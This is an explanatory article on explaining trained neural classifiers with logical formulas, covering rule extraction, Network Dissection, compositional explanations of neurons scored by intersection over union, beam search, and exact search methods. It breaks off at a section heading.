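# Explaining Trained Neural Classifiers with Logical Formulas

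## What a logical explanation of a trained classifier is

A logical explanation of a trained classifier is a readable formula, made of simple conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT, that describes how the classifier or some part of it responds to inputs. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph with a kind of scene, or a patient's record as "heart disease" or "no heart disease". When the classifier is a neural network, the conditions under which it picks a class are implicit in the values of its weights, often millions of them, which are learned in training. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave two reasons why these conditions are hard to work out from the weights. The effect of one input on the answer usually depends on the values of the other inputs, and a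 property that matters to people may correspond to a pattern across many units rather than a single unit.

### Neurons, concepts and connectives

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) examines ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, after training on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. In the simplest networks, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. ResNet-18 is convolutional, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a map of activations, high in some places and low in others. The last convolutional layer has 512 such neurons, and this section uses number 483 as its example.

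A concept is a property people can name, such as "water", treated as true or false of an input or part of it. For photographs, the parts are pixels, and human annotators have marked which ones show water. A concept's mask records where the concept is true. To compare neurons with concepts, Mu and Andreas made a mask for each neuron too. They stretched the neuron's coarse activation map to the size of the image and counted the neuron as active wherever its activation passed a threshold. They set each neuron's threshold so that the neuron was active at 0.5% of all locations in the data.

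The connectives work on masks pixel by pixel. "A OR B" is true where at least one of A and B is true, "A AND B" where both are, and "NOT A" where A is false. For neuron 483, Mu and Andreas found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A pixel of brown river satisfies it. A pixel of blue river fails because it is blue, and a pixel of brown field fails because it shows neither water nor river. A compositional explanation is a formula like this one, which joins several concepts to describe when a neuron is active. The length of an explanation is the number of concepts in it, which here is three.

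The usual measure of how well a formula fits a neuron is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of locations where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 locations and a formula is true at 150, with 50 in common. At least one holds at 200 locations, so the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. Counting agreements would be useless because a neuron is active at only 0.5% of locations. A formula that is false everywhere has an IoU of zero but agrees with the neuron at 99.5% of locations.

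### One label per neuron, and what it misses

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced this kind of matching for single concepts in *Network Dissection*. They first merged several labelled image collections into Broden, a probing dataset, which is data labelled with concepts and used to examine a trained network rather than to train it. Broden covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them labelled at the pixel level. They then ran the images through a network, made a mask for each neuron and computed its IoU with every concept. They labelled each neuron with its best-scoring concept and counted it as a detector of that concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. They reported that changing the threshold changed how many neurons qualified but not how the networks ranked against one another.

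Two of their experiments address whether such labels are meaningful. In one, they showed people the image patches that most strongly activated a neuron in AlexNet, an older image classifier, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of 256 neurons were interpretable by this test, and people accepted the automatic label for 71% of those, compared with 91% for human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted the automatic label for only 37% of interpretable neurons, because Broden contained few words for what those neurons detect.

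In the other experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons are worth studying. They randomly rotated the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it afterwards produces the same outputs as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%. At least in that network, concepts line up with individual neurons more than they would by chance, and this is a large part of the case for explaining neurons one at a time.

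Still, a one-word label can describe a neuron too narrowly. Network Dissection labels neuron 106 of the ResNet-18 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, just over the threshold. Mu and Andreas found that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. Their ten-concept formula joins bullring, pitch, tennis court, baseball stadium and several others with OR, rules out football fields and railings, and raises the IoU to 0.17. Anyone who had only the label would expect the neuron to be inactive on a photograph of a tennis court. The longer formula is an improvement but not a full account, since an IoU of 0.17 leaves most of the combined area unshared. Bau and colleagues also pointed out that a neuron that matches a sensible concept will score badly if the probing dataset lacks that concept, whatever label is chosen.

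Heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that counted most towards the network's answer, fall short in another way. *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) points out that they show where the important features are but not what they represent. A bright patch over a muddy river could mean that the network used the water, its colour or the trees mirrored in it. A heat map also has no natural way to show that the absence of something counted, which a logical formula can express with NOT. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) raises the concern that people tend to find in these maps what they already believed, and cites work by Adebayo and colleagues in which the maps could be independent of the model they were meant to explain.

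### What a formula explains and what it consists of

The formula for neuron 483 describes when that neuron is active. It does not determine which scene the network predicts, because that also depends on the other 511 neurons and on the weights connecting all 512 to the 365 classes. To explain a class decision, a formula has to describe which of all possible photographs the network classifies as "swamp". Explaining an individual prediction is a narrower task, since it only requires showing why the network classified one particular photograph as "swamp".

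A tiny network from Craven's thesis makes the difference between a class decision and an individual prediction concrete. It has five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The network adds up the weights of the inputs that are true, subtracts 9, and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. One formula covers every "yes" it can give:

(x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5) OR (x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5)

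An OR of several ANDs like this is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Suppose that x1, x2 and x4 are true and x3 and x5 are false. For this input, "x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5" is enough to explain the "yes". The sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and x3 and x4, with weights of 4 and 0, can never lower it. Without the condition on x5, the sum could fall to −3, so the "yes" would no longer be certain. The full formula also shows that x4 never affects the output, which the explanation of a single input could not establish.

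The conditions in Craven's rules use input features, the values that go into the network. This works well for a table of patient data, where a feature might be age or blood pressure, but poorly for photographs, because a condition on the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) note that researchers in several works have disputed explanations in raw features for similar reasons and called for something users can understand more easily. The obvious remedy is to use named concepts such as "water", but this requires labelled data and assumes that the chosen vocabulary fits the network.

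A formula can also consist of internal units. An invented example for the class "swamp" is "neuron 483 is active AND neuron 106 is not". Such a rule is close to the network's computation, but a reader learns little from it until someone explains the two neurons. One way to explain units is to replace each with a rule of its own. In another of Craven's examples, the output is true when h1 OR h2 OR h3 is true, where the h's are hidden units (units between input and output). The rule for h1 is "x1 AND x2", the rule for h2 is "x2 AND x3 AND x4", and the rule for h3 is "x5". Substituting these gives a rule that uses only the inputs. The same could work with concepts, for example by replacing neuron 483 with "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". But the concept formula fits its neuron only roughly, and every mismatch carries over into the combined rule.

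### Explaining a finished network or training for logic

Mu and Andreas searched for formulas without altering the ResNet-18. This is a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after a network's training is finished and leaves its weights unchanged. Trained-in logic, by contrast, comes from a network whose architecture or training objective was designed to yield readable formulas. Both approaches can link a neuron to a concept. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) describes the first as looking for the concepts that most activate a unit after training, and the second as requiring the unit to predict a concept during training.

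*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) takes the second route close to its limit. It pushes the weights towards whole numbers until neurons compute logical connectives and the formula can be read directly from the network. Leandro objects that post-hoc methods approximate, and that an approximation can be systematically wrong without its users noticing. Course slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) make the related point that a network never trained on a set of concepts may not have learned them. They add that building concepts in requires special training, and that the network may do worse at its actual task.

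Some methods are borderline cases. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) mentions two that insert an interpretable layer into an already trained model, including post-hoc concept bottleneck models. Because predictions then pass through the new layer, these methods explain the altered classifier and don't establish whether the original worked the same way.

### Fidelity and accuracy

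A rule for a class decision can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rule gives the true class. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same class as the network, even when that class is wrong.

A rule's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network, does not by itself determine its accuracy. Suppose a network sorts 100 inputs into two classes and is right on 90 of them, and a rule extracted from it agrees with the network on 92, so its fidelity is 92%. With only two classes, whenever the rule and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. If all 8 disagreements fall on inputs that the network got right, the rule is right on 90 − 8 = 82. If all 8 fall among the network's 10 mistakes, the rule is right on 90 + 8 = 98. Mixed cases fall in between.

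Real measurements show the same gap. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik approximated networks by decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of tests. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was 84.5% accurate and the tree 81.8%, with a fidelity of 94.1%. On a second task, recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree was right on 87.6% of the examples but agreed with the network on only 85.7%. Since this task has two classes and the network was 90.6% accurate, applying the arithmetic above in reverse shows that the tree must have corrected the network on roughly 6% of the examples and introduced new errors on roughly 9%.

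Those corrections are welcome if the goal is a readable replacement for the network, but they are faults if the goal is to explain what the network does, because a faithful rule reproduces the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Fidelity also measures only whether the rule and the network give the same answers. Craven and Shavlik's method used the network only to answer queries, so close agreement is no evidence that the network reaches its answers through tests like those in the tree.

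### From rule extraction to compositional explanations

The first method for extracting rules from a neural network appeared in 1988, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023). Craven counts Saito and Nakano's program, published that year, among the earliest. It searched for rules made of input features joined by AND, and had to limit their length because the number of possible rules grows so quickly. Each feature can appear, appear negated or be left out, so 20 features allow 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion. By the mid-1990s there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to review the field in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They warned that trained networks might not realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Research then declined, and El Mekkaoui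 and colleagues suggest this was perhaps because interest in neural networks had fallen. It has picked up again in recent years. Most of the methods they reviewed suit shallow networks, which have few layers between input and output.

Earlier work used rules to explain a network's answers. In 2017, Network Dissection instead matched individual neurons inside a deep image classifier to one concept each. Mu and Andreas reintroduced logic in 2020 by combining several concepts into a formula for a neuron, using a step-by-step search that keeps only the most promising formulas. Later work addresses weaknesses in this procedure. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the problem that such a search may miss the best formula. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses other models to produce the concept masks, so the vocabulary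 is no longer limited to what human annotators labeled.

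## Searching for the formula that matches a neuron

Mu and Andreas explained a neuron by searching for the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the neuron's mask. The network has to process the photographs only once, and the rest of the search consists of comparing masks and counting pixels.

### Masks for concepts and for neurons

The photographs came from ADE20K, one of the image collections merged into Broden. They carry labels for 1,105 concepts in four categories: scenes, objects, parts and colours. One pixel can have several labels. In an example from Bau and colleagues, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". If each pixel had only one label, a formula such as "cat AND black" could never be true.

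Scene labels, unlike the others, apply to whole photographs. In a photograph of a bullring, every pixel counts as "bullring", including any sky above the stands. Scene concepts therefore have very large masks, which affects the scores and the shape of the formulas.

A neuron's activation map is much coarser than a concept mask. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the map has 7 by 7 values, while the masks have 112 by 112 pixels. Mu and Andreas enlarged the map by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new position with a weighted average of the nearest original values. The result is smooth, so the neuron's mask consists of rounded patches that can't trace the outline of a lamp post, even if the neuron responds reliably to lamp posts.

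The enlarged map then becomes a mask through the 0.5% threshold. Write fₙ(x) for the activation of neuron n at location x, where a location is one pixel of one photograph. The threshold Tₙ satisfies

P(fₙ(x) > Tₙ) = 0.005

The mask Mₙ(x) is 1 where fₙ(x) is above Tₙ and 0 elsewhere. All 512 masks therefore cover about the same total area, whether a neuron's activations tend to be large or small. But the formula then describes only the neuron's strongest responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) criticise this as a partial view in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*.

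### The score and the space of formulas

Let L(x) be 1 where a formula L is true and 0 where it is false. In this notation, the IoU of neuron n and formula L is

IoU(n, L) = (number of x where Mₙ(x) = 1 and L(x) = 1) / (number of x where Mₙ(x) = 1 or L(x) = 1)

Both counts are summed over all the photographs before the division. A photograph where the neuron is inactive and the formula is false doesn't affect the score, and a photograph with large active areas affects it more than one with small active areas.

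IoU falls sharply when a formula covers much more area than the neuron. A formula that is true everywhere the neuron is active, but covers ten times the neuron's area, has an IoU of only 0.1. This is common for scene concepts, which cover whole photographs while the neuron is active in patches.

Mu and Andreas defined the possible formulas inductively, with two rules:

1. Every concept is a formula.
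2. Joining formulas with a connective gives a formula.

The first rule makes "water", "river" and "blue" formulas. The second makes "water OR river" and "NOT blue" formulas, and joining those two with AND gives "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The second rule also applies to its own results, so there are infinitely many formulas. Network Dissection is the special case that uses only the first rule.

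Capping the length makes the number of formulas finite, but it is still unmanageably large. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* counts formulas in which no concept repeats and each new concept is added to the end of the existing formula. With 1,105 concepts and the three connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, there are about 12 billion such formulas of length three and about 5 × 10³⁴ of length ten.

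### Beam search, worked through

Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which extends only a fixed number of the best partial formulas at each step. They set this number, called the beam width, to 10. The search first scores each concept on its own and keeps the best. It then joins each of these with further concepts, scores the new formulas, keeps the best ten of those, and repeats until it reaches the maximum length.

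An invented example shows the procedure with a beam width of 2. There are ten regions, and a neuron is active on 1, 2, 3 and 4. "Water" is true on 1, 2, 5 and 6, "river" on 3 and 7, and "blue" on 5, 6 and 8. The table gives all single concepts and the most relevant longer formulas.

| Length | Formula | True on regions | Shared with the neuron | Neuron or formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
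| 1 | water | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 1 | river | 3, 7 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | blue | 5, 6, 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | water AND NOT blue | 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | water OR river | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 2 | water OR blue | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| 3 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | (water AND NOT blue) OR river | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
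| 3 | (water OR river) OR blue | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |

At length one, the beam keeps "water" and "river". It drops "blue" as a starting point because "blue" shares no region with the neuron. The search can still add "blue" to a formula later, and the concept is valuable there after AND NOT.

At length two, the search joins each of the two formulas in the beam with each of the other two concepts by OR, AND and AND NOT, which makes twelve candidates. "Water AND NOT blue" removes regions 5 and 6, where the neuron is inactive, and scores 0.50. "Water OR river" adds region 3, where the neuron is active, but also region 7, where it is inactive, and scores 0.43. These two form the new beam.

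Adding "AND NOT blue" to "water OR river" gives a formula that is true on regions 1, 2, 3 and 7, with an IoU of 0.60. Adding "OR river" to "water AND NOT blue" gives a formula that is true on exactly the same regions. The two formulas differ in meaning, since a blue river satisfies only the second, but no region in the example is both river and blue, so the data can't distinguish them. Reading the first formula as evidence that the neuron ignores blue rivers would go beyond the data.

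A score of 0.60 is also the highest possible with this vocabulary. Region 4 has none of the three labels, so any formula built from them with OR, AND and AND NOT is false there. Region 7 has the same label as region 3, so every formula gives the same result for both. A higher score would require adding another concept to the vocabulary.

On the real data, each step of the search has roughly 33,000 candidates, because each of the ten formulas in the beam can be combined with any of 1,105 concepts using any of three connectives. La Rosa and colleagues estimate that the search takes at least (n − 1) × b times as long as Network Dissection, where n is the maximum formula length and b is the beam width. With a maximum length of 10 and a beam width of 10, that is at least 90 times as long.

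Beam search evaluates fewer formulas than an exhaustive search, but it has two limitations. First, it never reconsiders a formula it has dropped, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* reports that 10–40% of the formulas found by beam search are suboptimal when overlapping concepts are involved. Second, it adds only one concept at a time, so it can't reach a formula like "(table OR desk) AND (red OR brown)". The definition allows this formula, but building it requires forming two groups separately and then joining them.

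### Formulas for a scene classifier

Mu and Andreas ran the search on all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas raised it little further, so they kept the limit at ten for the rest of their analysis.

Some of that increase is automatic. A search that may use ten concepts can still return one, so raising the limit can improve the best score but can't lower it. For this reason, La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can artificially raise IoU. The gain is large enough to show that single labels left out much of what coincides with the neurons' activity, but it doesn't show that the neurons compute anything like the formulas.

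The fit remains loose. If a formula and a neuron cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.099 means that they share only about 18% of each area. Mu and Andreas suggest that the unexplained activity may be noise, mistakes by the neuron, or responses to concepts missing from Broden.

Their appendix lists neurons 0 to 39 in order, so the examples are not hand-picked, and they show the results better than the mean does. For most of them, more than half of the improvement in score comes by length three. Neuron 7's formula goes from "vineyard" (0.057) to "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" (0.127), and its score reaches only 0.133 when the limit is ten. Neuron 30's formula stops at six concepts although the limit is ten. Neuron 16 is an exception. Its score rises from 0.031 to 0.064 at length three and then to 0.112, as the formula adds an ice rink, a martial arts gym, a windmill, a boxing ring and several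 other places.

Neuron 3 shows how a long formula can partly describe a neuron and partly make up for crude masks. Mu and Andreas describe the neuron as detecting screens. Its single label is "auditorium", with an IoU of 0.094. Its ten-concept formula, which scores 0.230, joins auditoriums, theatres and conference centres with OR, excludes ceilings, adds blackboards, excludes floors, adds lecture rooms and excludes ceilings again. Because a scene label covers the whole photograph, the exclusions remove parts of the room where there is no screen. The second "AND NOT ceiling" is needed because adding "lecture room" brings the ceilings of lecture rooms back in.

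#### Meaningful and polysemantic neurons

A formula with many ORs could describe one general idea or several unrelated ones. To find out which was more common, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. One of these is Neuron 21, whose three-concept formula is "bookcase OR fire station OR book".

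Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 responded to concepts that looked alike in the photographs and were also related in meaning, such as kinds of towers or things found in bathrooms. The "bullring" neuron, which responds to sports fields in general, fits this description. A three-concept formula raises its IoU to 0.12, which is more than halfway from the single label's IoU to that of the ten-concept formula.

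Another 28 responded to something visually consistent, but the words in their formulas had no obvious connection, as in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape." In the photographs, these things all have vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search combined the closest labels available.

The remaining 10 neurons had formulas of the form "L₁ AND NOT L₂", which Mu and Andreas call specialisation. Neuron 483, with "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", is one example. These neurons respond to a narrower version of something Broden has a label for.

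The 69% includes the 28 neurons like the rail detector, whose meaning came from looking at the photographs and whose formulas alone would have misled a reader. Only 60 of the 128 neurons, or 47%, were both meaningful and described by a formula whose words make sense together. The line between the rail detector's group and the polysemantic one is a matter of judgement. Mu and Andreas classed "slum OR toilet OR pantry" as a detector of debris, and "courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom" as polysemantic because it mixes columns and chandeliers. Another viewer could reasonably have sorted these two differently. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where Mu and Andreas presented the work in 2020, noted that they had run no experiments with end users.

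In the appendix, Mu and Andreas also answer a reviewer who asked whether several neurons ended up with the same formula. Among single labels, only 42% belong to just one neuron. "Pool table" is the label of 15 neurons and "house" of 12. At length three, 97% of formulas are unique, and at length ten all of them are. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that neurons are more specialised than single labels suggest. They may be right, but the number of possible formulas grows so fast with length that even two very similar neurons would be unlikely to get identical ten-concept formulas. The repeats at length three are perhaps more informative. Four neurons share "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", and two share "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so neuron 483 has a close match.

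### Formulas for sentence pairs

The method needs masks, but they don't have to come from images. Mu and Andreas also applied it to natural language inference, in which a network has to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" class). Earlier work had suggested that networks often do this through shortcuts, such as associating particular words with particular answers.

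Mu and Andreas trained their network on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The network reads each sentence in both directions and turns it into a list of 512 numbers. It then combines the pair's two lists with their products and differences, and passes the result through two layers of 1,024 neurons before choosing one of three classes. Mu and Andreas examined the second layer, where the neurons respond to the pair as a whole and connect directly to the classes.

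A location x is now a sentence pair, and the probing dataset consists of 10,000 pairs that SNLI sets aside for validation. The concepts are properties of a pair that a program can check:

- whether one of the 2,000 most common words appears in the premise, or in the hypothesis;
- whether a part of speech, such as an adjective, appears in the premise, or in the hypothesis;
- whether the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their distinct words.

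The overlap is itself an IoU. "A girl in a pumpkin dress sitting at a table" has eight distinct words, and a hypothesis that adds "There is" to the front has ten. The two sentences share eight of the ten words, so their overlap is 80% and all four overlap concepts are true.

Mu and Andreas added an operator called NEIGHBORS to capture groups of words with similar meanings. It relies on GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. For a given word, NEIGHBORS is true if any of the five closest words appears in the relevant sentence, so the search doesn't have to join those words one by one with OR. The formula for neuron 133 is "NEIGHBORS(couch) OR inside OR home OR indoors OR eating", with every term applied to the hypothesis.

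The threshold is also different. These neurons output zero whenever the sum of their inputs is negative, so Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active when its output was above zero. They left out neurons that were active for fewer than 500 of the 10,000 pairs.

#### Gender, "nobody" and word overlap

Many of the resulting formulas look like the suspected shortcuts. Neuron 870, for example, is sensitive to gender. Its formula mainly requires "man" to appear in the premise and not in the hypothesis, with further conditions about "woman", "eating" and "dancing". The neuron pushes the network towards "contradiction", so a pair with a man in the premise and women in the hypothesis tends to get that answer, which is a reasonable guess for many pairs but doesn't require understanding the sentences.

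Its IoU is only 0.123, and one of Mu and Andreas's examples shows part of the reason. The neuron is strongly active for a premise about "a guy" and a hypothesis about "a woman", but the formula is false for this pair because it tests for the word "man". The neuron seems to respond to something broader than the formula captures.

Neuron 39 is a cleaner case. Its formula, which has an IoU of 0.465, requires "nobody" in the hypothesis and excludes a few features of the premise. Mu and Andreas note that earlier analysis of SNLI found "nobody" and "sleeping" to be the two words most strongly associated with contradictions. This neuron appears to have learned the association with "nobody" almost by itself.

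Neuron 99 responds to word overlap. The main part of its formula is true when the sentences share over 75% of their words, the hypothesis has no adjective and the premise doesn't contain "people". The neuron pushes the classifier towards "entailment". Repeating a sentence in nearly the same words usually preserves its truth, but changing one word can reverse the answer. The fit is again weak, with an IoU of 0.118.

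The highest of these scores is an IoU of 0.586, for neuron 473, which Mu and Andreas couldn't make sense of. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and rules out "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the hypothesis. Nearly every premise contains a noun, and few hypotheses contain any of those three words, so the formula is true of almost any pair.

Such a formula can score well because of the threshold. If a formula is true of every input, its IoU equals the share of inputs that activate the neuron. In the scene classifier this share is 0.5%, so such a formula scores 0.005, and a score of 0.1 is twenty times higher. For a language neuron that is active for 58% of pairs, such a formula would score 0.58. The IoUs of the two studies are therefore not comparable, and within the language study a high score means little unless we know how often the neuron is active. Consistent with this, the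 most common single label among the language neurons, shared by 17 of them, is "a noun appears in the premise".

In the language study, scores were still rising past a formula length of 30, whereas in the scene classifier they levelled off around ten. Mu and Andreas nonetheless found formulas of length five informative enough to work with. After finding the formulas, they tested them by asking whether well-explained neurons are associated with correct answers and whether a formula can be used to change the network's output.

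### Operators for position and for kinds of things

In the vision study, AND applies to a single pixel. "Dining room AND table" is true at the pixels of a table in a dining room, because the scene label covers the whole photograph. "Chair AND table" is false almost everywhere, because a pixel that shows a chair rarely also shows a table. These formulas therefore could not describe a neuron that responded to chairs next to tables. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for future work, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* credits Harth (2022) with adding relative position.

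In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu linked Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy by meaning, with "dog" and "cat" both under "animal". Broden has no masks for these more general concepts, so they built each one from all the pixels that belong to any of the more specific concepts below it. This turned 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts without new annotation.

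The mask for "animal" is the same as the mask for a long OR over all the labelled animals, but it counts as one concept. This would help a beam search, because a general concept could enter in one step instead of having to survive several rounds as a partial list. Massidda and Bacciu matched neurons to single concepts and did not search for formulas. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts they matched by IoU were general ones created by combining labelled concepts.

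A more general concept can fit a neuron worse. For neuron 196 in the last block of a ResNet-18, the IoU is 0.098 for "house", 0.035 for "shelter" and 0.031 for "building". The broader masks include many structures where the neuron is inactive, and every such pixel lowers the IoU.

Massidda and Bacciu also argue that IoU is a poor guide to polysemantic neurons when each label is a single concept. If a neuron responds to both bookcases and fire stations, neither label alone can cover all its activity, so both score low. They propose dividing the overlap by the area of the concept instead of by the combined area, which measures how much of the concept activates the neuron. By this measure the best label for neuron 196 is "bandstand", at 0.631, followed by "pavilion" and "shed". The measure ignores activity outside the concept, so a small concept can score highly while explaining very little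 of the neuron's activity. Joining the unrelated concepts with OR also addresses the problem, and it keeps IoU's penalty for unexplained activity.

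## Whether the search finds the best formula

Beam search returns the best formula it reaches, but its output doesn't show whether a better one exists. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, which La Rosa and Gilpin released in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, explains why scoring every formula is infeasible and presents a search that finds the highest-scoring formula without doing so.

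### Counting the formulas

With m concepts, c connectives and a maximum length of n, the number of formulas is

Σ (k = 1 to n) cᵏ⁻¹ × m × (m − 1) × … × (m − k + 1)

A formula of length k has k places for concepts, each with one fewer concept to choose from than the last, and k − 1 connectives between them. With Mu and Andreas's vocabulary, the 12 billion formulas of length three counted earlier make up nearly all the formulas of up to three concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that scoring them all takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is about 23,000 per formula, or roughly two for each pixel of a single mask. The estimate therefore seems to cover only one photograph, and the real number would be much higher.

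They also estimate that an exhaustive search would take about 400 million hours, assuming 0.005 seconds per formula. They seem to have multiplied the 0.005 seconds by the number of operations instead of the number of formulas. Their version of Broden has 1,198 concepts, which gives about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Scoring them at that speed would take about two and a half years for one neuron, which is still far too slow for a layer of 512 neurons.

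This count already reflects two restrictions: no concept repeats, and the formula grows by one concept at a time. La Rosa and Gilpin state a third, that joining two formulas that are both false at a location can't give one that is true there.

The ban on repeated concepts excludes no useful formulas of length three, because a formula of that length that repeats a concept is either always false or equivalent to a shorter one. The ban does matter for longer formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin say that earlier work already relied on all three restrictions, but Mu and Andreas's ten-concept formula for neuron 3 excludes ceilings twice, so their search must have allowed repeats.

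By contrast, a search that adds one concept at a time cannot build some formulas even at length three, such as "chair AND NOT (red AND dining room)".

OR, AND and AND NOT satisfy the restriction on connectives, but OR NOT doesn't, because "water OR NOT river" is true at a pixel of sky, which is neither water nor river. The restriction guarantees that every formula is false wherever the data has no label.

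### Making beam search faster without changing its result

A beam search spends most of its time building a mask for each candidate formula and comparing it with the neuron's mask. La Rosa and colleagues avoided most of this work with a quick estimate of each candidate's IoU, which they call MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic). The estimate is admissible, meaning that it may be higher than the true IoU but never lower.

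MMESH works out the largest overlap a formula could have with the neuron and the smallest area the formula could cover. It uses the size of the mask for each part of the formula in each photograph and the number of pixels that mask shares with the neuron, which the search already has or can look up. It also uses the smallest rectangle that encloses each mask and the largest rectangle that fits inside it.

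Suppose a neuron is active at 50 pixels of a photograph. "Water" covers 200 pixels and shares 30 with the neuron, while "river" covers 120 and shares 25. "Water OR river" can share at most 50 pixels with the neuron, because the neuron is active at only 50. If the river might lie entirely within the water, the formula could cover as few as 200 pixels, so its IoU could be as high as 50/200, or 0.25. But if the rectangles enclosing the water and the river overlap by only 40 pixels, the formula must cover at least 200 + 120 − 40 = 280 pixels, and its IoU can't exceed 50/280, or about 0.18. In the real search, MMESH adds up these counts over all photographs before dividing.

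The search sorts the candidates by estimate and computes exact IoUs, starting with the highest estimate. It can stop when the next estimate is lower than the worst score in a full beam. Each remaining candidate's true score is at most its estimate, so none of them could enter the beam. The final formula is therefore as good as the one ordinary beam search would find.

In a test on 100 neurons, ordinary beam search computed an average of 39,656 exact IoUs per neuron, and the version with MMESH computed 129. With less information, MMESH saved less. The search computed 23,602 exact IoUs with mask sizes alone, and 5,990 with the overlaps but no rectangles. La Rosa and colleagues report that the time per neuron fell from over 60 minutes to under 2. But the search can still miss a better formula outside the beam.

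### A search that guarantees the highest score

La Rosa and Gilpin needed estimates for the whole space of formulas, including those that beam search never reaches. Their starting point is to separate locations with exactly one concept from locations with several. Let N be the number of locations where the neuron is active. Let S₁ and Sₘ be the numbers of one-concept and several-concept locations where neuron and formula are both true, and let E₁ and Eₘ be the corresponding numbers where only the formula is true. Then

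IoU = (S₁ + Sₘ) / (N + E₁ + Eₘ)

This is the same IoU as before, with its parts counted separately. Locations without any concept affect it only through N, since every formula is false there.

The separation helps because the one-concept counts can be computed exactly. If a pixel's only label is "water", joining "water" to any other concept with AND makes the formula false at that pixel, and joining them with AND NOT leaves it true. With OR, the one-concept counts of the two sides add up. Uncertainty remains only at locations with several concepts, where the two sides may overlap.

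Even there, the possible counts are bounded. Suppose the neuron is active at 100 locations that contain several concepts. The current formula is true at 60 of them, and a new concept is true at 70. The table shows how many of the 100 the combined formula could cover.

| Connective | Fewest | Most | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 70 | 100 | The smaller set may lie inside the larger, or together they may cover everything |
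| AND | 30 | 60 | 60 + 70 exceeds 100 by 30, so at least 30 must overlap |
| AND NOT | 0 | 30 | The new concept leaves only 30 locations free |

The same reasoning gives limits on the number of locations where the formula is true and the neuron is inactive. The search uses a table made beforehand to check whether two concepts ever share a location in the data. If they never do, it uses exact counts instead of limits.

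#### Ruling out formulas in bulk

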